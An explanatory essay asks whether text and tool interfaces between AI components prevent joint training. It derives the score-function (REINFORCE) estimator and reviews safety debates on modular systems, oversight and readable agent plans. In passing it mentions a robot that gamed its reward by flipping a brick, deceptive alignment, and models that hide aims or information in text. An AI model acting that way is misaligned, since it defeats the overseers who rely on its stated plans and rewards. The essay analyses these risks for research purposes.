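# Do Non-Differentiable Interfaces Prevent Joint Optimization of AI Components?

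## What is a non-differentiable interface, and what might it protect?

Many AI systems consist of several parts that work in sequence. For example, a language model may write a search query, a search engine may return documents, and a second model may write an answer from them. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, call this a compound AI system, meaning one that handles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers or external tools. Their colleagues at Databricks, a data and AI company, found that 60% of large language model applications used some form of retrieval and 30% used chains of several steps.

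A module is a part of an AI system with its own input and output, and an interface is whatever one module passes to another. It can be a vector (a list of numbers), a symbol, a text message or a tool call. Engineers train a single neural network with backpropagation, which calculates how each number inside the network should change to improve the result. This calculation relies on small changes in one part causing small, smooth changes in the next. Words and tool calls do not change smoothly, so backpropagation stops at them. An interface that stops backpropagation in this way is called non-differentiable.

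Some people draw the reassuring conclusion that if no training signal can cross the boundary, the modules on either side cannot adapt to each other and the system stays modular. Whether that follows depends on what the boundary blocks and what "modular" means.

### A query writer, a search tool and a reader

Suppose a user asks why cities stay warm at night. A language model, the query writer, turns the question into the query "urban heat island night temperature". A search tool returns a few passages, and a second language model, the reader, answers from them. A grader gives the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody grades the query or the passages. A run from question to grade is called a rollout, and the grade is called an outcome reward. Joint optimization means adjusting two or more of the modules to raise the average grade.

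*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu et al., 2025) treats a nearly identical system as the canonical case. In that version, the query writer may run several times before the reader answers. Each module's intermediate reasoning stays inside that module, and only the finished query is passed on.

The motive for training the parts together is to fit them to each other. Ideally, according to Zaharia and colleagues, the model would write queries that suit its particular retriever, and the retriever would favour results that suit that model. Tuning each part alone may not achieve this. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) observe in *OPTIMAS* that well-tuned components can still work badly together, because an upstream component has no information about which inputs help the ones downstream.

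### What backpropagation does

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights so that a measure of error, the loss, goes down. To know which way to move a weight, one needs a slope: how much the loss changes when the weight changes by a tiny amount. This slope is the derivative, which Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, define in the standard way for a function $f$ at a point $w$:

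$$f'(w)=\lim_{\delta\to 0}\frac{f(w+\delta)-f(w)}{\delta}$$

If the derivative is positive, the loss rises with $w$, so training lowers $w$, and if it is negative, training raises $w$. Gradient descent repeats the step $w \leftarrow w-\gamma f'(w)$, where $\gamma$ is a small step size. A network with many weights has one derivative for each weight, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives.

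Backpropagation computes the gradient for layers that feed into each other. Take two layers with one weight each. The first multiplies its input by $w=2$ and the next multiplies the result by $u=3$, so an input of 1 becomes 2 and then 6. If the right output is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 1. The calculation begins at the end:

- The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2.
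- The output moves three times as fast as the value between the layers, so the slope for that middle value is 2 × 3 = 6.
- The input is 1, so the slope for $w$ is also 6.
- The slope for $u$ is 2 × 2 = 4.

A step of size 0.01 gives $w=1.94$ and $u=2.96$, and the loss falls to about 0.55.

Multiplying slopes in this way is called the chain rule. The correction to $w$ includes the number 3 from the other layer. Each layer's update therefore depends on what the other layer currently does, and over many steps the two layers adapt to each other.

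The gradient also affects how many numbers an optimizer can adjust. Without derivatives, an optimizer can only try settings and compare the results. According to Blondel and Roulet, that approach works for fewer than about ten adjustable numbers, while optimizers with derivatives can handle millions or billions.

### Where the calculation stops

For the query writer, the chain rule would have to look like this, with $\theta$ for the writer's weights, $q$ for the query and $R$ for the grade:

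$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial q}\cdot\frac{\partial q}{\partial \theta}$$

Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, break the problem down in the same way, with one factor that runs through the module that makes the choice and another that runs through everything downstream. The reader's weights are easier to train. If the loss depends on the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer, ordinary backpropagation can train the reader on whatever passages arrive. Training the query writer requires both factors, and either can fail in a text pipeline.

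The factor $\partial q/\partial\theta$ is either zero or undefined because the writer makes a discrete choice. A language model scores every candidate for the next word and then picks one. Suppose "heat" scores 2.0, "warmth" scores 1.5, and the writer picks the word with the higher score. If a small change in a weight raises 2.0 to 2.001, the query stays the same, and so do the passages, the answer and the grade. The slope is exactly zero. The output changes only where the two scores tie, and it jumps there, so no slope exists. Niculae and colleagues study the smallest case, a choice between 0 and 1 that depends on the sign of a single number. They find that the derivative is zero almost everywhere, which rules out learning by backpropagation.

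Language models often draw the next word at random, with probabilities computed from the scores. If "heat" and "warmth" were the only candidates, "heat" would come up about 62% of the time. The word still changes abruptly, but the probabilities change smoothly with the weights, and so does the average grade over all the queries the writer might send. Gradient estimators for discrete messages use this smoothness.

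The factor $\partial R/\partial q$ fails for another reason. The search tool is an ordinary program that accepts strings. A derivative measures the response to arbitrarily small changes in the input, and strings can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. A keyword engine cannot look up a query halfway between "heat" and "warmth". Niculae and colleagues give the example of a compiler, which cannot run a blend of two programs. Neither a smoother query writer nor access to the search engine's source code would help.

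Not every program is an obstacle, though. In *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs*, Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues (2024) study neural networks that feed an ordinary program or a call to a language model. They treat that next stage as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs, but note that techniques exist for training through a program written in a differentiable logic language.

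A model behind an application programming interface (API), a service that takes requests over a network, has gradients, but the company that runs it does not share them. A developer whose reader is a commercial model sends text and gets text back. How much more an API allows is a business decision that can change. According to an OpenAI notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can run fine-tuning jobs, which adjust a hosted model's weights, through January 6, 2027, but cannot create new ones after that. By contrast, Thinking Machines, another AI company, offers Tinker, an API whose commands include one that computes gradients and one that updates weights. The company lists open-weight models from one billion to more than a trillion parameters. However, those gradients are for the hosted model's own weights, and a query that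 arrives as text is still a string of discrete words.

A single pipeline can have all three obstacles. The writer picks words, the search engine is a program, and the reader may be a rented model. Removing one obstacle leaves the other two.

### A claim about method

Wu and colleagues call end-to-end optimization of compound systems "fundamentally challenging" because the systems are non-differentiable. *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, a survey by Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), contrasts single networks, which backpropagation trains end to end, with compound systems, which "are built from non-differentiable components and thus require novel optimization methods". Zaharia and colleagues had made the same point about search engines and code interpreters a year earlier.

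This means that backpropagation alone cannot train the parts together. Lee and colleagues review 26 methods that do so in other ways. Ten of them fine-tune a model's weights, and most of the rest adjust prompts, worked examples or the layout of the system. Wu and colleagues follow their warning with a method that beats strong baselines by 11.92% on average across five compound systems.

The survey's formal definition of the goal shows why this is possible:

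$$\max_{\Phi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu\big(\Phi(q_i),m_i\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole system, $q_i$ is one of $N$ user questions, $m_i$ is information for grading, such as the correct answer, and $\mu$ is the grade. The formula contains no derivative, so anyone who can run the system and grade its answers has a well-defined target. In *Rewrite What Matters* (2026), for example, one model rephrases a question, a frozen model (one whose weights and prompt stay fixed during training) answers it, and the accuracy of the answer is the only reward for the rephrasing. Only the rephrasing model learns, so this is not joint optimization, but its reward for a text message depends entirely on the answer produced on the other side of the interface.

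If blind trial and error stops working at around ten adjustable numbers, it won't work on a language model's billions of weights. A boundary could therefore give some protection in practice, even though it doesn't make joint optimization impossible in principle. How much protection it gives depends on how well other methods can recover the missing slope, and how much computation they need.

### Three things "modular" can mean

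Even if the boundary stopped every training signal, it would still be unclear what it had protected, because people use "modularity" for at least three different properties.

One is separate training, which does not adjust the query writer based on how well the reader performs or adapt the reader to the queries the writer tends to produce.

A non-differentiable interface might also preserve the ordinary meaning of messages. When a system sends the query "urban heat island", it is looking for pages about urban heat islands, and an engineer can tell this from the log. Niculae and colleagues say traditional pipelines are transparent in this way because people can inspect the intermediate results directly.

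A non-differentiable interface might also protect independent replacement, which means an engineer can swap the search tool for a different one without changing the writer or the reader, and expect the system to keep working. Ziems and colleagues have something close to this in mind when they praise modular programs for being controllable and for letting each module be tested in isolation.

Of the three properties, a non-differentiable interface directly affects only separate training, and even there it blocks only backpropagation. Messages are readable because they use words that people already share, and modules are replaceable because both sides follow a common convention. Two teams could agree on a fixed vector format, train their modules separately and exchange them freely, even if the interface between them were differentiable. Conversely, a text interface might carry queries that only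 one search tool handles well, which would make that tool hard to replace even though people can read the queries.

There is evidence that this happens. In *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Retriever-Specific Query Rewriter with Unstructured Real-World Documents*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a separate query writer for each of four search tools at LG Uplus, a South Korean company. The keyword tool matches exact words, the semantic tool compares vectors that represent meaning, the hybrid tool merges the results of both, and the fourth searches images of pages. The search tools stayed fixed. The reward was mainly the rank of the right document, so training didn't involve a reader. Cha and colleagues then tested each query writer on the other tools. The scores below run up to 100, and a higher score means the right document appeared nearer the top of the first three results.

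| Search tool | Original question | Untrained writer | Writer trained for keyword | Writer trained for semantic | Writer trained for hybrid | Writer trained for page images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 72.90 | 20.01 | 79.66 | 10.28 | 74.61 | 21.44 |
| Semantic | 74.09 | 25.56 | 56.43 | 71.02 | 72.76 | 27.92 |
| Hybrid | 81.93 | 26.99 | 72.39 | 65.45 | 81.20 | 27.07 |
| Page images | 73.84 | 73.53 | 41.30 | 42.29 | 77.60 | 82.10 |

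Replacing the semantic tool with the keyword tool while keeping the old writer would lower the score from 71.02 to 10.28. Every message in the experiment was text, and no gradient passed through any search tool. The tools never learned from the writers, yet most of the writers were no longer interchangeable, and some of the wording had moved away from natural language.

The untrained writer scored only 20.01 on the keyword tool, far below the original question, so much of the collapse comes from using a small model that writes poor queries even before training. The writer trained for hybrid search did well on all four tools. On the semantic tool, it beat the writer trained for that tool, though neither matched the original question. This kind of training can therefore make a writer dependent on the tool it was trained with, but the risk varies with the tool.

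Cha and colleagues present query rewriting as good for modularity because a company can adapt the query writer without retraining its retriever or rebuilding its index. They also recommend a separate writer for each search tool. The two positions are compatible because adapting a writer to a search tool leaves the tool unchanged but makes the writer specific to it.

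## Who has relied on boundaries between components, and why?

People who find text boundaries reassuring may believe that nobody can train modules together across one, or make the weaker claim that doing so takes too many resources to happen often. Different evidence would refute each claim.

### The barrier argument

The strong version runs as follows:

1. To optimize two modules jointly, a developer needs the derivative of the final score with respect to whatever passes between them.
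2. No useful derivative passes through a text message or a tool call.
3. Developers therefore cannot jointly optimize modules that communicate in this way.
4. Modules that nobody optimizes jointly do not adapt to each other.
5. A system made of such modules therefore stays modular.

No derivative passes from the search tool back to the query writer, but it is doubtful that joint optimization needs one. A single experiment could refute that claim if it trained two modules on the final score, with only text passing between them, and the system improved more than when only one module was trained. The query writers that Cha and colleagues trained became dependent on search tools that never changed, which is evidence against the claim that modules don't adapt without joint optimization.

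The weak version accepts that a signal can cross:

1. Some methods can train modules across a text boundary without a derivative.
2. These methods give a much noisier signal than backpropagation, so they need many more rollouts for the same improvement.
3. Developers have limited budgets and will usually gain more by training or replacing each module on its own.
4. Most modules in practical systems will therefore stay separately trained.

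One successful experiment would not refute the weak version of the claim, that joint training is too expensive to be practical. Refuting it would take cost measurements showing that joint training beats separate training on the same budget, or evidence that companies routinely pay for joint training. Whether the claim holds may also vary by system, since some finish a rollout in seconds and others need hours. It can change as computing gets cheaper, so any safety case that relies on the weak version depends on computing staying expensive.

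Both versions are reconstructions. Researchers often state the premise about derivatives, as Wu, Lee, Zaharia and their colleagues do. But the best-known defenders of systems built from separate parts give other reasons for expecting the parts to stay separate.

### Drexler's bounded services

Much early writing on AI risk was about a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), an agent that could do almost any task and improve itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler (2019) expects something closer to a collection of specialized services. One system translates, another plans routes, another proves theorems, and others develop new services. Together they can cover any task without any single system having to do them all.

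His main reason is that optimization narrows a system when resources are scarce. A car built for racing, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. If developers optimize a translation system and penalize computing time, optimization tends to remove any ability to plan vehicle routes, because that ability uses computing time without improving translation. The argument works only if the task has limits in space, time and scope, and if the objective penalizes resource use and side effects. Developers can set the penalty for computing above its market price to shape the system more strongly.

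In Drexler's view, optimization pressure keeps each service to its own task. This is nearly the reverse of the barrier argument, which treats optimization pressure as a threat and relies on the boundary to block it.

He also argues that knowledge divides into areas that people can learn separately. They can learn organic chemistry and financial management in parallel, for example, because neither subject depends much on the other. He finds the same pattern in a translation network that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. A managing component sends each sentence fragment to a few small networks from a pool of thousands. The small networks had the same design but specialized in different aspects of the text during training. Shazeer and colleagues trained the whole network together, so the specialization did not come from a barrier to joint training.

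Other arguments for boundaries are about engineering. Developers can test a vision component by itself, reuse it elsewhere, and have competing systems check each other's proposals. Packing everything into one agent would hide these functions without removing the need for them.

Drexler does not object to end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system based on its final result, or to reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what its actions achieve. He expects developers to use both for particular services. But he doubts that anyone would train one undifferentiated system this way to hold conversations, drive cars and do AI research. A driving system that learns only on roads, for example, will rarely see a child chase a ball. A separate model of human behaviour could learn this from playgrounds, where it is common.

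None of these reasons depends on the type of interface between services. In discussing controls at boundaries, he argues that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, "regardless of how internal communications are encoded". He says components can be distinct and still deeply integrated. To match tasks to services, he suggests representing both as vectors and looking for services that lie close to the task. He imagines jointly training the components that request services and those that provide them, so that their vectors line up. In correspondence that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah later published with his permission, he also listed joint fine-tuning as one way to integrate systems that often work together.

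Proof that training signals can cross text would therefore not weaken Drexler's case, but evidence that one broadly trained system outperforms a collection of specialist systems at similar cost would. He also leaves open the risk that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he calls for further study of how to avoid it.

### Three replies about end-to-end training

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that such services would stay competitive. He gives the example of writing his own essay, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing.

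He objects to the requirement that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules connect, though he says he is not arguing against modules themselves. He argues that people don't know which cognitive structures work best, so a system that learns its own internal connections will outperform one that has to use connections people designed. If developers drop the requirement that each service perform a known task, calling a component a "service" offers little reassurance, because each lobe of the human brain would also count as one.

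This is a problem for the barrier argument even if no training signal can pass through a message in English. On Ngo's view, developers who kept English would lose to developers who replaced it with learned vectors, so the boundary would last only as long as people accepted that disadvantage. He also worries that the service coordinating the others could use them to pursue a goal of its own. That service would need broad knowledge of the world and probably very long training episodes.

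Shah, who wrote a widely read summary of Drexler's report in 2019, attributed the classic AGI risk to training that optimizes the system as a whole, so that it uses all of its intelligence to pursue one long-term goal. Another researcher, Wei Dai, asked why someone couldn't connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, give the pair internet access, and have an AGI. Shah replied that nobody would have trained the pair end to end, so its goal would depend on what a user asked the planner to do. He conceded that this did not clearly solve any major problem, but he thought the main advantage was that a person could inspect the plan before the second service acted on it.

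His position depends on how developers train the system, and he did not expect them to avoid training the components jointly. He thought that with enough data, computing power and capacity, an opaque and well-integrated system would beat a modular one on any particular task, though the modular one would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Two years later he described a moving frontier, in which structured systems handle the hardest tasks of the day, end-to-end systems gradually replace them, and people then build structured systems for still harder tasks.

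One reader asked Shah why services could not be differentiable with respect to each other. A shared language model, for instance, could receive error signals from the text classifier, keyboard autocorrect and translation system that relied on it. The reader suggested approximate backpropagation where the connections were less smooth. Shah broadly agreed. He thought the main drawback would be that the shared representation would become harder for people to read as it became more specialized to those services.

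The third reply concerns the claim that joint optimization needs derivatives. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems limited to giving advice will lose out to systems that act. The essay also describes neural networks with an external memory, which have to choose what to read from it. Their designers either find a clever way to backpropagate through that choice or use a method such as REINFORCE. REINFORCE tries out choices, scores the results, and makes the choices that came before good scores more likely. It needs no derivative of the score with respect to the choice. Researchers have used reinforcement learning in a similar way for translation and summarization, where no simple differentiable measure captures the quality of the whole text.

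The essay is less damaging to the weak version. Gwern warns that adding learned actions makes a system harder to build, can greatly increase the computation needed for training, and may save data or require more. He also predicts better final performance, with an advantage that will probably grow as datasets get larger and hardware gets faster. If that is right, the practical barrier to joint optimization weakens over time.

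### Christiano and Habryka on language model agents

In 2023 the debate moved to language model agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan, use tools and check results. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that such agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He had in mind agents in which both the task each call handles and the interface through which it passes its result are understandable to people.

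Christiano argued that the agent would tend to avoid sub-plans that people find unacceptable, because the model's guess about what a person would do or approve of shapes the action at each step. Another of his reasons was that nobody has to write down a measurable goal that the agent could exploit. A good arrangement of calls also lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability, which mattered to him because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. He tied that risk to the complexity of whatever developers optimize end to end, and thought the risk would fall as systems relied more on interfaces "designed by humans rather than optimized".

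The protection Christiano described depends on humans designing the interface. If developers train components to write English messages that raise the final score, the interface is no longer purely a human design, and the protection shrinks even though everyone can still read the words. In the same discussion, he advised minimizing black-box end-to-end optimization. Where reinforcement learning was necessary, he preferred to reward each action according to an overseer's judgement of it, without looking at its consequences.

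Oliver Habryka, another participant in AI safety debates, thought this described few real systems. He thought Auto-GPT, a well-known agent that split goals into subtasks, did not work, and he knew of no natural task on which handing subproblems to separate model calls beat good prompting. Another participant offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, whose creators had shown that parts of the surrounding program mattered to its performance. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get similar results mostly by training the model, with a much smaller program around it.

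He expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated, game-like environments. The agents would learn long-term planning and do more of that planning internally, where people would struggle to audit it. He considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop.

Christiano also guessed that end-to-end optimization would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than those from training on human ratings. He expected widening gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after written reasoning, and its answers with tools. He gave a 50% chance that splitting a problem among model calls that each receive only part of it would help about as much as written reasoning does. He thought that even after end-to-end reinforcement learning, models would use tools made for people and steps that at least looked understandable. Habryka expected end-to-end optimization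 to make a big difference. He also predicted that written reasoning would become a less faithful record and that reasoning inside the model would become dominant.

Developments in 2025 and 2026 support Habryka's view of training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers and for following a format. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. That April, OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach its o3 and o4-mini models to use tools. Ziems and colleagues, among others, have since trained several modules on their shared final result. In 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5, which includes a coordinating model that it trained to assign work to helper models whose weights it kept fixed.

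Christiano predicted the form of reasoning more accurately than Habryka did. The models that gained from this training write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they use search engines and other tools that people designed. Reasoning inside the model has not replaced written reasoning in the way Habryka predicted, although R1-Zero's chains mixed languages and were often hard to read. The evidence on decomposition is less clear. Dividing work among several calls has proved useful, but in Kimi K2.5 training shapes how the coordinator divides it, so people no longer design that part by hand.

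R1-Zero shows that grading a model's final answer can train it to write better text leading up to that answer, on a large scale and with large gains. It is one model reading its own text, so it doesn't show two modules learning together. Still, the result makes it hard to treat text as a barrier to training, even where text remains useful for inspection.

### Agents that keep their plans in English

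The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in detail for what they call language agents in 2023. Such an agent stores its beliefs, desires and plans as English sentences in a file, and a surrounding program repeatedly prompts a language model to choose actions based on them. Their main example is a simulated town that Park and colleagues built earlier that year. Each resident's observations go into a written memory, and a language model picks out the important ones and writes a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up wanting to run in a local election, and by evening the town was discussing his chances.

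Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are easier to direct and monitor. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. A developer can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and can read its plan before it acts.

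They then estimated how much this reduces the danger. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had broken the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI into a chain of conditional probabilities. Once AGI exists, the remaining four multiply to about 10%:

$$0.4\times0.65\times0.4\times0.95\approx0.1$$

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents might reduce two of these tenfold and halve a third:

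$$0.04\times0.325\times0.04\times0.95\approx0.0005$$

That is 0.05%. With more cautious reductions they got 1.9%. The figures illustrate their argument and do not measure anything.

Some have argued that a language model inside an agent would find it hard to pursue hidden aims, because nobody tells it that its answers control an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent runs. To remember a secret plan, it would have to write it in a file that people can read. The argument assumes that the model learns nothing from the agent's successes and failures. This protection comes from separate training and a readable memory, and it would work just as well if derivatives could pass through the file.

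One reader questioned whether the file's text can be taken literally, since a programmer could write an agent that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before acting. The two philosophers answered that anyone who knows the agent's program can work out the translation. That is a good answer when a person wrote the reversal into the program. But if training changes how the model uses words, the translation is in the model's weights, and reading the program won't reveal it.

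Another reader objected that developers would make agents more capable by training the language model with reinforcement learning on the agent's tasks. This could produce effective but unexpected actions, and lead the model to drift away from ordinary language or hide information in it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had accepted that if language agents fell behind, money would move to reinforcement learning, and they urged developers to invest in language agents instead. OpenAI's training of o3 to use tools is close to what the reader predicted. The low estimates apply, at best, to agents whose developers have decided not to train the model on the agent's results.

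## How can a training signal cross a discrete message?

When the query writer draws its words at random, the average grade changes smoothly with the writer's weights, even though each query is discrete. The score-function estimator estimates the slope of that average using only the queries the writer sent and the resulting grades.

### Deriving the score-function estimator

Let $m$ be a message, $p_\theta(m)$ the probability that a sender with weights $\theta$ sends it, and $r(m)$ the average reward that follows. The function $r$ covers everything beyond the sender: the search tool, the reader, the grader and any randomness in them. The average reward over all messages is

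$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_m p_\theta(m)\,r(m)$$

Changing the sender's weights changes how often it sends each message. It doesn't change what the search tool and the reader do with a given message, so $r(m)$ stays fixed and the derivative applies only to the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_m r(m)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(m)$$

This is already correct, but nobody could compute it for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-word queries. A developer can try only a few of them, so the sum has to become an average over queries that the writer actually sends. Multiplying and dividing each term by $p_\theta(m)$ puts it in that form:

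$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_m p_\theta(m)\,r(m)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(m)}{p_\theta(m)}$$

The fraction is the derivative of a logarithm, since $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$. Therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(m)\big]$$

To use the formula, a developer runs the system once, records the message and the reward, and multiplies the reward by the gradient of the message's log-probability. The result is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, meaning it is right on average, and averaging over many rollouts makes it more precise. Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(m)$ the score, which gives the estimator its name. The division by $p_\theta(m)$ gives each appearance of a rare message more weight, to correct for how few rollouts contain it.

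The formula uses only the gradient of the query writer's log-probability and the final reward, which is a number. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the log-probability of a query is the sum of the logs of these probabilities. The logs are smooth functions of the weights, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the sum inside the writer. The formula doesn't contain $\partial R/\partial q$ or $\partial q/\partial\theta$, the chain-rule factors that failed for the writer, so the search tool can be a program and the reader can be a commercial model that returns only text. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a review of such methods, notes that the estimator works with any system whose outcome one can observe, including simulators and other black boxes.

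According to the review, several groups derived the formula independently in the 1960s, including one that was designing stable nuclear reactors. Its use in neural networks goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the name REINFORCE. Williams considered networks of units that each produce an output at random, in the simplest case a 0 or a 1, and pass it to other units. After each trial, every unit receives the same reward $R$ and changes each of its weights $w$ by

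$$\Delta w=\alpha\,(R-b)\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, $p$ is the probability of the output the unit produced, and $b$ is a baseline subtracted from the reward. Williams proved that with a common step size, the average update is proportional to the gradient of the average reward. Every connection between those units was a discrete interface, so the mathematics of training across discrete interfaces is more than thirty years old.

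Williams also explained that REINFORCE, unlike backpropagation, does not use information about how each unit affects other units, even its immediate neighbours. It adjusts each unit according to the correlation between that unit's random variations and the reward. Everything else that affects the reward adds noise to that correlation.

### A choice between two messages

A very small example shows how much noise there can be. A sender has one weight, $\theta$, and two possible messages. It sends $a$ with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and $b$ otherwise. Message $a$ always earns a reward of 11, and $b$ always earns 10. The average reward is

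$$\mathbb{E}[R]=11p+10(1-p)=10+p$$

Its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. At $\theta=0$, the sender chooses each message half the time, so the true gradient is 0.25. The score is $1-p=0.5$ for $a$ and $-p=-0.5$ for $b$.

| Message | Reward | Score | Estimate from one rollout | Estimate after subtracting 10.5 from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 11 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| $b$ | 10 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.25 |

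Without the subtraction, the two estimates still average to the true gradient, 0.25, but each is at least twenty times too large and one has the wrong sign. Their variance, the average squared distance from 0.25, is 27.56. Averaging $n$ rollouts divides the variance by $n$, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the remaining error. Reducing the standard error to 0.025, a tenth of the true gradient, takes about 44,100 rollouts.

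The noise comes from the 10 points that both messages earn, which push the sender strongly towards whichever message it just sent. With a step size of 0.1, a single rollout in which it sends $b$ moves $\theta$ from 0 to −0.5 and cuts the probability of the better message from 50% to 38%. Williams described this case as a biased random walk. The sender drifts towards the better message on average, but it may settle permanently on the worse one.

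### Subtracting a baseline

With a baseline of 10.5, the reward for $a$ becomes 0.5 and the reward for $b$ becomes −0.5. Multiplying each reward by its score gives exactly 0.25, so a single rollout gives the exact gradient, which even 44,100 rollouts without the baseline only estimate. Williams noted that for a choice like this one, every update moves the sender towards the better output if the baseline lies between the two rewards.

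Subtracting a constant looks as if it should change the answer, but it doesn't, because the scores average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(m)\big]=b\sum_m\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(m)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_m p_\theta(m)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Probabilities add up to 1, so making one message more likely makes the others less likely by the same total. In the example, the baseline subtracts 5.25 from the estimate whenever the sender chooses $a$ and adds 5.25 whenever it chooses $b$. These corrections cancel on average, but within each rollout they remove the whole error.

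The proof requires the baseline to be independent of the message the sender chose. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that breaking this rule biases the gradient and can make the result of training worse. In the extreme case, if the baseline were the reward for the chosen message, the difference between reward and baseline would always be zero and the sender would never learn.

A baseline can rarely remove all the variance. It can in the example partly because there are only two messages, each with a fixed reward. Suppose instead that the grade is 1 or 0 and the reader answers correctly 60% of the time after message $a$ and 50% after message $b$. The true gradient is now 0.025. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 21,900 rollouts without a baseline and about 9,800 with the best constant baseline, 0.55. The remaining variance comes from randomness in the reader's answers,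 which no constant baseline can remove. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation in Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2021) notes more generally that even an ideal constant baseline can leave substantial variance.

The best constant is also hard to calculate. For a single weight, with $s$ for the score, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give it as

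$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,s^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

This is an average of the rewards in which messages with large scores count for more. In the 11-versus-10 example, it equals the ordinary average reward only when the sender is equally likely to choose either message. When the sender chooses $a$ 80% of the time, the average reward is 10.8 but the best baseline is 10.2. For a model with many weights, *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives a similar formula that uses the squared length of the score vector.

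Most developers therefore settle for the average reward. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites earlier analysis showing that this captures most of the benefit. In the example at 80%, it reduces the variance from about 16.6 to 0.06. But the average reward is unknown too, because it differs between easy and hard questions and changes as the system learns. Some developers train a second model to predict it. Others run the system several times on the same question and use the rollouts as baselines for each other.

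The leave-one-out method gives each rollout a baseline equal to the average reward of the others. For $G$ rollouts on one question, the baseline for rollout $i$ is

$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Because the rollouts are independent, this average doesn't depend on the message in rollout $i$, and the estimate stays unbiased. In the 11-versus-10 example with two rollouts, half of the pairs contain the same message twice and give an estimate of 0, while the other half contain one of each message and give 0.5. The estimates average 0.25, which is the correct value, and 100 pairs reduce the standard error to 0.025. This takes 200 rollouts instead of 44,100 and doesn't require knowing the average reward in advance.

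A simpler method, used in the popular language-model training algorithm GRPO, subtracts the average of the whole group, including the rollout in question. This breaks the independence rule, but *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the damage is mild if nothing else changes. The result is the leave-one-out estimate multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. With two rollouts the estimate is half the correct size, and with eight it is seven eighths. Its direction is unchanged, so a larger step size compensates.

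Small groups still give a rough baseline. For grades of 1 or 0 and a 50% success rate, *Le Critique* (2026) calculates that the leave-one-out average has a typical error of 0.19 with eight rollouts and 0.13 with sixteen. But if the total number of rollouts is fixed, doubling the group size halves the number of different questions the system can practise on.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that groups of two to eight answers tend to give too little credit for success on hard questions and too much on easy ones. Suppose a system answers a question correctly 5% of the time. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the group average is 12.5%, so the correct answer gets a credit of 0.875 instead of 0.95. This is compatible with the leave-one-out proof, which shows that the update is unbiased when averaged over all groups. Most groups for such a question contain only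 wrong answers, and their update is zero.

### One term for each trained module

Some modules in a pipeline choose at random and others don't. Schulman and colleagues worked out the general case using what they call a stochastic computation graph, a loop-free diagram of a calculation with arrows from each step, or node, to the steps that use its result. A deterministic node, such as a search tool, always gives the same output for the same input. A random node, such as a sampled query, draws its output from probabilities that depend on its inputs. Some nodes are costs, and the aim is to reduce their average total.

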